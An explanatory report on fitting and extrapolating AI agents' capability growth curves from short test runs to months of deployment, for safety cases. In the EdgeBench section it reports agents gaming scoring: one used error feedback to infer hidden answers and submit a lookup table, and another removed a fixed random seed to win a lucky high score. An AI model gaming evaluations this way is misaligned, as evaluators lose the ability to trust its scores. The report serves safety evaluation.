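# Extrapolating AI agent capability curves from short test runs to months of deployment

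## What is being extrapolated, and from what to what?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Many agents now also keep records from one task to the next, so an agent that has worked for a month may do a job better than an identical one that started this morning. To measure any improvement, evaluators run an agent for some hours or days, score it repeatedly and fit a curve to the scores. Extrapolation means using that curve to estimate the agent's score at a time after the last measurement.

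Suppose a developer tests an agent for 72 hours on tasks that resemble breaking into a computer network. Its scores rise steeply on the first day, slowly on the second and hardly at all on the third. The developer plans to run the agent continuously for 90 days and wants to state in advance that its skill at intrusion will stay below some dangerous level throughout. The third day's results seem to support that claim, but the test covers only three days of operation, and the planned run is thirty times as long.

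### How an agent improves while its model stays the same

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that govern how the model responds to input. Developers generally don't change them between releases. If the same agent does better in week five than in week one, the difference usually comes from what the model is given to read and which tools it can use. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal memory, held in the model's weights and temporary states, from external memory, which consists of text records and databases outside the model. The memory that grows in the developer's case is external.

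Persistent memory means notes, files or records that an agent keeps after a session ends and reads in later ones. The AI Village uses a simple version. It is a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models pursue goals together, each with its own computer. As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, the software prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down what it wants to keep. The new entry goes at the end of the agent's memory, and a new session starts with that memory in view. Once the memory passes a certain length, the agent has to condense it, and useful information can be lost. For example, an agent will sometimes leave out the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. Choosing what to keep is difficult because, as Anthropic put it in *The components of agent memory* (2026), an agent has to select what is worth remembering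 before it knows what comes next.

A skill library is a store of procedures, often code, that an agent writes and reuses. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate such skills, gives the example of Voyager, an agent that builds up executable programs while exploring the video game Minecraft and reuses them in a new world.

*Designer-RSI* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the skill library of a graphic design agent over five rounds of growth. The agent's language models, its more than 230 tools and the grading stayed fixed, and only the skill files changed. In each round the agent worked through about 300 design briefs. The system drafted a new skill after the same gap appeared three times, and queued an existing skill for revision after two failures. It accepted an edit only if the edit improved the result on at least one sampled brief and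 worsened it on none. The library grew from 76 skills to 139. On 200 separate briefs, the share on which the agent met every requirement rose from 24% with no skills to 32% with the final library. It had already reached 30% after the first round, so the later rounds added two points, or four briefs.

Improvement during use depends on feedback, such as test failures, error messages and graders' comments, to indicate which attempts are worth keeping. Anthropic also sells a scheduled process called "dreaming", introduced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Between sessions, software reviews past transcripts and stored memories, extracts recurring mistakes and workable routines, and reorganises the memory. Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits memory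 with a 97% cut in first-pass errors at the retailer Rakuten. These are customers' figures in a vendor's announcements, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect, but they do show that companies now deliberately pay for improvement during use.

### From a three-day test to a 90-day claim

An accumulation run is a test in which an agent keeps its memory, files and skills from one step or task to the next, so that it can improve. Many evaluations deliberately prevent this. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent skills, by default gives every run a new session, working directory and memory, because repeated runs would not otherwise be interchangeable. This is a cold start, in which the agent begins with empty memory. In a warm start, it begins with memory and skills that it has already accumulated. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026),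 for instance, the warm agent first attempts ten practice tasks, an expert marks each attempt, and software distils the lessons into a playbook that the agent uses in deployment. The terms are not always used this way. Du and colleagues apply "cold start" to the 76 skills that they drew from help articles before any user traffic, although an agent with those skills does not start empty.

Deployment age is how long an agent has been accumulating experience since it last started with an empty memory. If an operator wipes the memory, the age returns to zero, however long the product has been on sale. If the developer deploys the agent for 90 days with the memory of its three-day test still loaded, it will be 93 days old at the end. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) complain in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that evaluators still mostly treat long-lived agents as if they were freshly installed, which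 amounts to measuring them at an age near zero. Evaluators can instead measure an agent's performance repeatedly as its deployment age rises and fit a formula, called a growth curve, to the results.

The developer wants the curve to support an inability argument, which is the argument that a system is acceptably safe because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability as being unable to do the thing "even absent any safeguards". According to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short companion piece from what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the argument is implicit whenever somebody uses capability tests to show that a system is safe.

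Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how to argue that a system is incapable of causing harm. A red team, which looks for ways to cause harm with the system, lists the strategies that a user or the system itself might pursue. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies, and checks that the system still fails them after extra training on exactly those tasks. The system must also remain incapable throughout the deployment window, the period the safety argument covers, even as it learns and people modify it. Learning adds little concern if the system starts every job afresh, but an agent that accumulates experience requires evidence about what it will be able to do later in the window, and an extrapolated growth curve is an obvious candidate.

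The extrapolation ratio measures how far the curve has to be extended. It is the deployment age a claim is about, divided by the longest age tested. Ninety days of continuous work is 2,160 hours, which is 30 times a 72-hour test and 180 times a 12-hour test. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of day-long tasks, uses both test lengths, with 12-hour runs for most of its results and 72-hour runs for a small subset.

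The gap between test and deployment can look large or modest depending on how time is plotted. On a linear axis, a 72-hour test covers about 3% of the 90 days. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of time takes up the same width, the unobserved stretch from hour 72 to hour 2,160 is about four fifths as long as the observed stretch from hour 1 to hour 72. After a 12-hour test, the unobserved stretch on the logarithmic axis is about twice as long as the observed one (own calculations).

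### Three different horizontal axes

AI researchers plot performance against several quantities that all seem to mean "more" or "later", and it is easy to misapply a conclusion from one plot to another.

Training scale is the oldest of these. Pretraining scaling laws relate a model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it, all of which developers settle before anybody uses the model. Release date is another. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an explainer last updated in March 2026, plots successive models, with each point representing a different one. It shows that the length of coding task leading agents can complete doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, and every four months in 2024–2025.

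The developer's claim is about how one agent, with one set of weights, performs as it accumulates experience in deployment. A steep trend across model releases is no evidence that this agent will keep improving after its third day, nor is a plateau in its scores evidence that the next model will stall. Progress across releases does affect the agent's performance over time if the developer puts a newer model into the running agent. At a doubling time of four months, the task length that the best available model can handle grows by about two thirds in 90 days (own calculation).

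The data behind the release-date trend come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its measure of task difficulty has a misleading name, the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors lists common misreadings, the first being that the horizon is how long an AI can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

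METR does not count a series of short jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a horizon of a few hours could work on such jobs for 90 days and store lessons from each. Its deployment age would then be 2,160 hours, even though its horizon would describe only the individual jobs.

### Calendar days, active hours, tasks and tokens

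The length of a 90-day deployment can also be measured in several ways. Evaluators can use calendar time, which includes periods when the agent does nothing, or active hours, which include only the time it spends working. They may instead count completed tasks or tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Calendar time and active hours are the same for the agent that works without a pause, which is why 90 days could become 2,160 hours above, but few agents work like that. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes products that appear to run constantly but are idle most of the time. An event starts the agent, which works briefly, saves a record, and becomes idle again.

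In the AI Village, active time is much shorter than calendar time. When Binksmith described it, the agents worked four hours each weekday, or 20 hours a week. On that schedule, 90 calendar days contain about 257 active hours, 12% of what continuous operation would give, so the extrapolation ratio from a 72-hour test is 3.6 instead of 30. A full year would contain 1,040 active hours, equal to about 43 days of continuous work (own calculations). The schedule can also change while an agent is running. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, gives a later figure of eight hours a day, which doubles the experience the Village's agents gain per working day.

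Agents that share a memory can also accumulate experience faster than calendar time passes. Anthropic's dreaming process pools lessons from several agents. Ten agents working around the clock with one shared memory would collect 21,600 agent-hours in 90 days, 300 times as many as a 72-hour test of a single agent (own calculation), though they may well learn less from ten hours in parallel than one agent would from ten hours in sequence.

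Researchers have not settled on a common unit. Du and colleagues count briefs and rounds, while Zhu and colleagues count sessions (between 50 and 200). *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits curves to the early part of agents' runs and extrapolates to later computation. These units can't be converted at a fixed rate, since an agent probably retains more from an hour of varied work with clear feedback than from an hour of routine. Using a curve in one unit to support a claim in another also requires knowing how heavily people will use the agent.

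### The inference, premise by premise

The developer has 72 hours of scores and wants a conclusion about every hour up to 2,160. Drawing that conclusion from a growth curve requires five premises.

1. The measurements reflect capability. The test tasks have to stand in for real intrusion, and the scores have to show what the agent could do if it, or someone using it, tried. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of step substitution: a claim about the test replaces a claim about the world, on the assumption that tasks and test conditions are representative.
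2. The functional form is right. The functional form is the type of formula that the evaluator chooses for the curve. An S-shape levels off at a ceiling. A straight line against the logarithm of time rises more and more slowly but never stops.
3. The parameters are well estimated. Within an S-shape, the height of the ceiling comes from a limited number of noisy scores, and the estimate has to be close enough that the error is still tolerable at hour 2,160.
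4. The same process continues. Whatever drove the agent's growth in the first three days, and whatever slowed it, has to go on operating in the same way, without a break, a point at which the curve changes from one trend to another.
5. The deployed system stays the one tested. The agent keeps the same model, tools, memory software and access. Zhu and colleagues list routine events that would violate this, among them replacing the model that maintains the memory and flushing or migrating what the agent has stored.

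If all five premises hold, the curve's value at 90 days gives the agent's capability at that point, within the margin of error, and the developer can compare it with the dangerous level. If one fails, the claim is unsupported but could still be true, since the agent might stay harmless for reasons unrelated to the curve. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. The 72 hours of scores bear directly on the choice of formula and its parameters. A longer run on the same tasks would not show whether those tasks represent real intrusion, because that depends on the tasks themselves. The last two premises concern what happens after day 3, and the developer has to assert them before any of those days has happened.

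## How well do fitted curves describe agents over hours and days?

A developer can check two of the five premises, the choice of formula and the estimates of its parameters, against existing scores. ByteDance's Seed research group released the largest collection of such scores in July 2026 with *EdgeBench*, which reported that agents' average progress follows one simple curve very closely. The curve describes the first 12 hours well. Researchers have tested much less whether it predicts later progress, and they have not tested it over the months that the developer needs to forecast.

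### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation, 19 in professional knowledge work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 games. One task is to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, another is to plan vehicle routes, and another is to write a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack. Human experts needed an average of 57.2 hours per task, among the tasks for which the researchers recorded a time. The researchers looked for tasks that no current agent could complete perfectly, so that a flat stretch in the scores would not just mean that an agent had reached full marks. None of the six families is network intrusion, so for the developer who wants to rule out skill at intrusion, the benchmark is evidence about how agents' scores tend to grow, but little evidence about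 that skill itself.

*EdgeBench* tested five models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours per attempt, which produced 402 learning curves per model. These runs add up to 24,120 hours (own calculation), so the roughly 38,000 hours that ByteDance reports must include longer runs and side experiments. The reported total is more than four years of agent time, but each run starts afresh on a single task, and the longest runs behind any of the published fits lasted 72 hours.

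The agent works in a sealed software environment where it can write code and run its own tests. The hidden tests are in a second environment that the agent can't access. When the agent submits its work, the judging software runs the hidden tests and returns a score, error messages or other feedback, depending on the task. At fixed intervals, the software also copies the agent's work and scores it without showing the agent the result, so evaluators can see progress between submissions.

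Even when the tests are hidden, an agent can exploit the scoring feedback instead of solving the task. While ByteDance's researchers were building the benchmark, one agent made more than 400 submissions on a fluid dynamics problem and used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers. It then scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best physics-based submission had scored 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks and restricted the feedback, but they acknowledge that these measures do not block every such attack.

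### The log-sigmoid curve and its parameters

The curves use best-so-far scores: the highest score a run has reached up to a given time. ByteDance's researchers averaged these over all the tasks and fitted a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has spent on the task, S(t) is the average best-so-far score, and Smax is the fitted ceiling, where the curve levels off. The midpoint, tmid, is the time at which the curve reaches half of that ceiling. The steepness, β, determines how quickly the curve climbs. The ratio of the score already gained to the score still missing below the ceiling is 1 at the midpoint, and each doubling of time multiplies it by 2^β, which is about 1.9 for the steepest of the five curves and 1.4 for the shallowest (own calculation).

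The table gives the average scores out of 100 that *EdgeBench* reports, followed by the fitted parameters. The last column is an own calculation.

| Model | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 10 h | 12 h | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint | Steepness | 12 h score as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 h | 0.93 | 93% |
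| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 h | 0.53 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 h | 0.49 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 h | 0.44 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 h | 0.93 | 91% |

GLM-5.1 has the highest fitted ceiling of the five, although it came fourth at 12 hours. Its scores were still climbing when the runs ended, so the formula places its ceiling above them. On the fitted curves, Opus 4.8 reaches 90% of its ceiling after about 8.5 hours, within the test, while GLM-5.1 would need about 700 hours, or a month of continuous work (own calculation). The ceiling for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects a slowdown the researchers observed, but the one for GLM-5.1 depends mostly on the formula. ByteDance's researchers describe the ceiling as the score attainable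 over the fitted period and warn against reading it as an indefinite upper bound.

R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, is between 0.997 and 0.999 for all five models. But a high R² is easy to get with this kind of data. The researchers found that the fit became steadily closer as they averaged over more tasks, and an average of best-so-far scores can never fall. Many different curves closely fit a smooth line that rises and gradually slows. A straight line against the logarithm of time, which has no ceiling, reaches an R² of 0.994 on the six GPT-5.5 scores in the table and 0.97 on those of Opus 4.8 (own calculation). On the full data, the log-sigmoid fit clearly better than the straight line but only slightly better than several other S-shaped curves.

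### Forecasts over a few hours

A fitted curve has seen all the scores it is judged against. In a forecast, the evaluator fits the curve to the early scores only and then checks it against later ones. ByteDance's researchers did this once, fitting each model's curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicting the rest of the 12. For all five models the typical error stayed below one point out of 100. (The errors in these studies are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.)

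The accuracy of the fitted curves has to be judged against how much the scores changed after hour 6. Assuming that each model's score stayed at its hour-6 level would have given an error, measured against the scores at hours 8, 10 and 12, of 1.7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3.5 for GLM-5.1 and something in between for the others (own calculation). The curves clearly did better, but no model gained as much as five points over this period, and the extrapolation ratio was only about 1.8.

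The forecast was weakest for GPT-5.4, whose later scores drifted away from the curve. *EdgeBench* attributes this to more frequent interruptions in the service running the model during the second half of the runs. It keeps such failures in the data because deployed agents face them too. That seems reasonable, but it also means that a forecast can go wrong within hours for reasons unrelated to learning.

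The log-sigmoid again fitted closely for 28-hour runs on 80 tasks with four models and for 72-hour runs on 18 tasks with two models, with an R² of at least 0.993 for every curve. But *EdgeBench* fitted each curve to the whole window, so scores from the third day helped set the parameters of the 72-hour curves. These results show that an S-shape can still describe average progress over three days, since a sharp late acceleration in the average would have spoiled the fit. They do not show that anyone could have predicted the third day from the first. *EdgeBench* does not report a test of that, which would require fitting the curve to hours 0 to 12 and comparing it with hours 12 to 72, an extrapolation ratio of six.

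Zheng and colleagues compared curve forecasts with simpler alternatives, so their results tell us more about what a curve adds. They studied 71 tasks in ten categories, with 22 from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, and 49 from *EdgeBench*. For the *EdgeBench* tasks they reused ByteDance's published average curves, so most of their evidence is a reanalysis of the same runs, not an independent replication. They fitted the *EdgeBench* scores from hours 2 to 8 and predicted the scores at hours 10 and 12. On AutoLab they fitted scores from the first 60% of each run's time budget and predicted the scores at 80% and 100%.

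The preferred method is a logistic curve in log time whose starting level and growth rate depend on the model's results on 29 other benchmarks, condensed into five numbers. Its error, averaged over the ten categories, was 2.31 points, compared with 2.52 for a separate logistic curve fitted to each model and 3.10 for assuming no change after the last early score. The preferred method's error was thus about a quarter lower than the error from assuming no change.

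Even this margin is slightly overstated, because Zheng and colleagues used the later errors in deciding to condense the benchmarks into five numbers. When they chose how many numbers to use from the early scores alone, the error was between 2.43 and 2.49, hardly better than for the separate curves. In two of the ten categories, assuming no change was more accurate than every fitted curve. These were AutoLab's system optimisation tasks (an error of 1.71 against 3.41 for the best curve) and *EdgeBench*'s software engineering tasks (1.19 against 1.86). Of the ten categories, these two are probably the closest to what the developer's intrusion tests would involve.

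Forecasts of this quality can still be useful. Zheng and colleagues used a related method to decide when to stop runs that were unlikely to improve much further. In a replay of past runs, the rule cut running time by about a third and reduced the final score by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on *EdgeBench*. Stopping a run too early loses a few points, but missing a late gain is a much more serious error when a developer is using the forecast to rule out a dangerous capability.

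### Learning, luck and unfinished work

A rising best-so-far score does not prove that an agent is learning, because with enough attempts one will score well by chance. *EdgeBench* describes an extreme case found during the benchmark's development. In the NetHack task, an agent removed the fixed random seed from its program because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

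To separate learning from luck, the researchers compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on 17 tasks. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and the feedback it had received. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, with everything wiped in between, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of six restarts averaged 36.1. Luck across repeated attempts therefore cannot explain all of the growth, at least for this model on these tasks.

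The 6.9-point difference reflects more than learned skill, because the continuous agent also kept its unfinished work. If a program takes five hours to build, an agent that starts over every two hours will never finish it, but a continuous agent could finish it without learning anything. The score on that task is the same whether the agent carried forward a half-built program or an insight into the problem. The distinction matters a lot for a 90-day deployment, because an insight might help with the next job, while a half-built program would be of little use.

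The software around the model also affects how much an agent carries forward. ByteDance's researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, letting it keep either 200,000 or one million tokens of text in view before the software condensed the text. With the higher limit, it scored 5.8 points more after two hours and 4.4 points more after 12. In another experiment, on 14 tasks, the software prompted the agent to set itself a goal and keep it active until the work was validated. This raised GPT-5.4's average score from 26.1 to 31.8 but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. The results varied a good deal from task to task, and some rest on fewer than three runs, but differences of this size are larger than the forecast errors above. A growth curve therefore describes a model together with its software, and a developer who changes the memory settings after the test needs a new curve.

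### Declines and jumps that the curves leave out

If an agent breaks its own program in hour nine, its best-so-far score stays at the level of hour eight, so a curve fitted to such scores cannot turn downwards. This is a cautious way to assess danger, since a single success may be enough to cause harm. But evaluators cannot tell from these scores whether the agent is losing skills or merely failing to gain new ones, and those two situations can develop very differently over the following weeks.

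Averaging over tasks hides jumps on individual tasks. According to *EdgeBench*, some single-task curves rise steadily, some rise quickly and then flatten, and others stay low for hours and then jump. The smooth S-shape appears only in the average over many tasks. If a model went from zero to full marks on one task overnight, the average over 134 tasks would rise by about 0.75 points (own calculation). That is less than the one-point error that counts as a successful forecast, so the forecast would still look excellent even if that task were the dangerous one. A good fit to the average therefore does not show that growth on a particular skill will be smooth.

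Zheng and colleagues also found that a rising average score can hide a fall in the share of models still improving. Between the end of the first measured interval and the end of the last, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9. Over the same period, the share of models that improved on a given task within an interval fell from 83% to 48%. The drop appeared in all ten categories and remained when the researchers ignored gains of less than 0.1 points.

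Part of this decline follows from the choice of intervals. On the *EdgeBench* tasks, the first interval runs from hour 2 to hour 4, which doubles the elapsed time, and the last runs from hour 10 to hour 12, which adds only a fifth. On a logarithmic axis the last interval is about a quarter as long as the first (own calculation), so any curve in log time would predict fewer improvements in it. Zheng and colleagues also fitted a relation between a model's predicted average gain and the share of tasks on which it improves. When gains are small, halving the average gain reduces the number of improving tasks to about 30% of what it was, so the gain on each task that does improve must grow by a factor of about 1.7 (own calculation). If that relation holds, late progress consists of fewer but larger steps, and a nearly flat average can still include sizeable gains on a few tasks.

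### From one task to many

In all of these runs, the agent works on a single problem. A deployed agent does many jobs in sequence, and the developer needs to know whether its 500th job goes better because of the 499 before it. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this. After each task, its agent stores a record of what the task required and a condensed script of the steps it took. For each new task, the software searches for records with a similar aim, prioritises those that have proved useful before, and gives the best ones to the model.

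On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the agent's success rate with the model Qwen 3.5 rose from 63.0% to 82.6% over 15 passes, and 71% of the gain came by the fifth pass. With a second model, Nex 1.1, the rate rose from 60.8% to 83.0% over 12 passes, and its gains were similarly concentrated in the early passes. On OpenRCA, a benchmark for diagnosing computer system failures, the rate with Qwen 3.5 rose from 11.9% to 29.6% in eight passes.

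These gains are large, but Nie and colleagues define a pass as one complete run through the full set of tasks, so every pass repeated the same ones. From the second pass on, the store may have contained the agent's earlier attempt at the same fault, and a search for records with a similar aim was likely to find it. By the last pass, the agent had already seen every problem 14 times. Some of the improvement may well come from general lessons about fixing software, but the experiment cannot separate these from memories of particular fixes.

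The repetition also makes the flattening hard to interpret. At a success rate of 63.0% the agent fails 185 of the 500 tasks, and at 82.6% it fails 87 (own calculation). With so few failures left to correct, progress on a fixed set of tasks has to slow even if the agent's general ability is still growing at the same rate. A deployed agent keeps meeting new tasks it can learn from, so the plateau after the fifth pass is poor evidence that it would level off.

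Nie and colleagues argue that their agent learns reusable strategies rather than memorising answers. To support this, they gave a new agent the records from earlier runs of another benchmark, OneMillion, and its mean score on that benchmark rose from 20.6 to 48.4, with gains in all five subject areas. But the records and the test came from the same benchmark, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation either. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested transfer from one benchmark to another.

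Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, also repeated tasks, but they compared agents with and without memory. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their agents handled 97 customer requests to a simulated bank, four times each. Without memory, the success rate stayed flat over the four trials, so repetition alone did not help. With memory and a verdict of right or wrong after each conversation, Mistral Large's overall success rate was 1.6 times that of the agent without memory. The ratio rose to 2.6 when the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after every failure.

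In that last condition, after the agent failed a task, it had the solution available for its next attempt. Even so, it solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved, and it failed the other 62 in all four trials. Stored experience evidently does not automatically improve performance, which is a reason to doubt that gains would accumulate in any simple way over months.

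Agents in real use usually get poorer feedback than in any of these experiments. *EdgeBench*'s judge can return scores and error messages many times a day, and Tablan and colleagues' agents receive a reliable verdict after every conversation. Nie and colleagues point out that real deployments seldom provide such explicit signals, and that the mix of tasks changes over time. Less feedback would probably slow an agent's growth, while more varied work could either slow or prolong it, so it isn't clear whether a curve from these benchmarks would overestimate or underestimate growth in deployment.

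A better test of accumulation would score the agent on tasks it has not practised, as Du and colleagues did with their graphic design agent. That agent gained much less than the roughly 20 points seen on repeated software tasks, though the two kinds of work are too different to compare directly. Most of its gain came in the first round, so there was too little later growth to fit a curve to.

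## How wide is the uncertainty months past the last measurement?

To show that an agent will stay below a dangerous level for 90 days, a developer needs a plausible range for the agent's score by then, as well as a best guess. The evaluator's choice of formula affects that range more than the scatter in the measurements does. Formulas that match the same 12 hours of scores almost perfectly can differ by nearly 30 points out of 100 at day 90.

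### Several formulas fit the same 12 hours

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* compares five functional forms on its average scores. Four are S-shaped in the logarithm of time or close to it: the log-sigmoid, the log-probit, the log-Gompertz and the Weibull curve. Their typical errors were between 0.390 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.717 for the fifth, a straight line in log time. The straight line is clearly worse, but a difference of 0.014 points is too small to choose between the S-curves. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that its data cannot separate the log-sigmoid from the log-probit, the two symmetric curves, whose leveling-off mirrors their initial rise.

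They chose the log-sigmoid because of what it implies about how agents make progress. If y is the share of the ceiling an agent has reached, the log-sigmoid's growth per unit of log time is proportional to y(1 − y). The researchers interpret y as the parts of the problem already solved, which help with the rest, and 1 − y as the parts still to be solved. A Weibull curve describes progress from repeated independent attempts, and they reject it partly because continuous runs beat repeated restarts. They say they have not ruled out the alternatives empirically, and they propose a test based on where growth is fastest, which should be at about 50% of the ceiling for the log-sigmoid, 37% for the log-Gompertz and 63% for the Weibull.

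That test is hard to carry out because an evaluator must already know the ceiling to tell whether growth was fastest at 37% or 50% of it. In the published fits, four of the five models also pass their midpoint within the first 1.2 hours, so the answer would depend mostly on the start of each run.

GPT-5.5's published scores rise from 36.8 at 2 hours to 48.4 at 12 hours, and extrapolating them shows how much the choice of curve matters. The table lists four curves fitted to all six scores and gives their values at 72 hours and at 2,160 hours, or 90 days of continuous work (own calculations).

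| Curve | Largest miss on the six scores | R² | Score at 72 h | Score at 2,160 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, ceiling 54 | 0.2 | 0.999 | 53 | 54 |
| Log-sigmoid, ceiling 60 | 0.2 | 0.999 | 55 | 59 |
| Log-sigmoid, ceiling 100 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 61 | 79 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.4 | 0.994 | 60 | 82 |

If the dangerous level were 65, the agent would never reach it on the first two curves but would reach it after about 146 hours, or six days, on the other two (own calculation). Every curve in the table fits all six scores to within half a point.

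The two log-sigmoid rows matter most for the developer because they share a formula. Even if ByteDance's researchers are right about the functional form, these six scores fit a ceiling of either 60 or 100, and the resulting forecasts for day 90 are 20 points apart. Scores from the first hour would help distinguish the two curves, which differ by about three points at the half-hour mark (own calculation), but the forecast for the third month would then depend on how the agent behaved in its first 30 minutes.

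There are good reasons to doubt the straight line. ByteDance's researchers object that it can never level off, although agents reach a ceiling on many tasks within the test. Zheng and colleagues found that a logistic curve did better than a straight line in log time in eight of their ten task categories. The line must also fail eventually because scores cannot exceed 100. But the GPT-5.5 line only reaches 100 after about 32,000 hours, or more than three and a half years (own calculation), so that limit doesn't rule out a straight line over 90 days.

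The published fits also imply that GLM-5.1 eventually overtakes Opus 4.8, even though it scores only 37 after 12 hours, against 51 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.1 has the higher fitted ceiling, 63 against 55, so its curve moves ahead after about 360 hours (15 days) and leads by 59 to 55 at day 90 (own calculation). This could happen if GLM-5.1 keeps improving after Opus 4.8 has stalled, but GLM-5.1's six published scores barely constrain its ceiling. A log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 50 fits them to within 0.4 points, and one with a ceiling of 100 fits them to within 0.3. The lower ceiling gives 49 at day 90 and no overtaking, while the higher one gives 74. The scores of Opus 4.8 constrain its ceiling more tightly because they have nearly levelled off. A curve with a ceiling of 60 misses one of them by about 0.6 points, and a curve with a ceiling of 100 misses by about a full point (own calculations).

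The choice of formula can matter a good deal even without extrapolation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) re-estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 with 11 alternative methods. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for a 50% success rate and 2 for an 80% rate. Several methods were about equally accurate at predicting groups of tasks left out of the fit. The usual estimate is about 12 hours and METR's tasks run to more than 20, so the methods disagreed within the range of the data, though near its edge. METR also found that data at one end of a curve can change the estimate at the other. When its analyst refitted the curve as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

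### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate early

Researchers who study populations, epidemics and tumours have fitted S-curves for much longer than AI evaluators have. The basic difficulty is visible in the equation for ordinary logistic growth:

y′ = k y (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current size, y′ its rate of growth, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so the ceiling barely affects growth. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, conclude that early data provide a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point, where growth begins to slow.

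The log-sigmoid has the same problem. Well before its midpoint, the score is approximately Smax (t / tmid)^β. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by a factor of 2^(1/β) leaves this expression unchanged. With GPT-5.5's published steepness of 0.53, that factor is about 3.7 (own calculation), so an agent with the same steepness, twice the ceiling and a midpoint 3.7 times as late would have nearly the same early scores.

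Simulations support this. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted logistic curves to artificial data and found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data covered only the early and middle part of the growth. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* used 22 simulated measurements of a growing ball of tumour cells over five days. The final size had to exceed the sizes already observed, but the measurements set no upper limit on it. An inability argument needs an upper limit on what the agent will be able to do, and scores from an early growth phase provide only a lower limit.

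A good fit can be misleading in epidemic forecasting. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, fitted logistic curves to France's cumulative COVID-19 cases between 4 and 20 March 2020, when the outbreak was still growing quickly. Leaving out the most recent days changed the forecast much more than leaving out the earliest ones. Yet R² was above 0.99 in every case, and the calculated confidence intervals were no wider than the line on the plot.

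They then replaced the last data point with random values centred on the reported count, with a standard deviation of 20%, and repeated the fit 100 times. The forecasts of the final total varied too widely to be informative for the United Kingdom, which was at an early stage of its epidemic, and varied less for Italy, which was further along. The last point matters so much because any slowdown appears there first. The agent scores show the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. Raising GPT-5.5's 12-hour score by half a point raises the best-fitting log-sigmoid ceiling by about six points (own calculation).

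*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, records a disagreement about how much of a growth curve forecasters need to see before they can estimate its ceiling. Some researchers hold that no estimate is trustworthy before the midpoint. Others, Debecker and Modis, have published tables showing how uncertain the ceiling is, given how much of the curve the data cover and how noisy the data are. These tables are for logistic curves, so they help only if growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues argue that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

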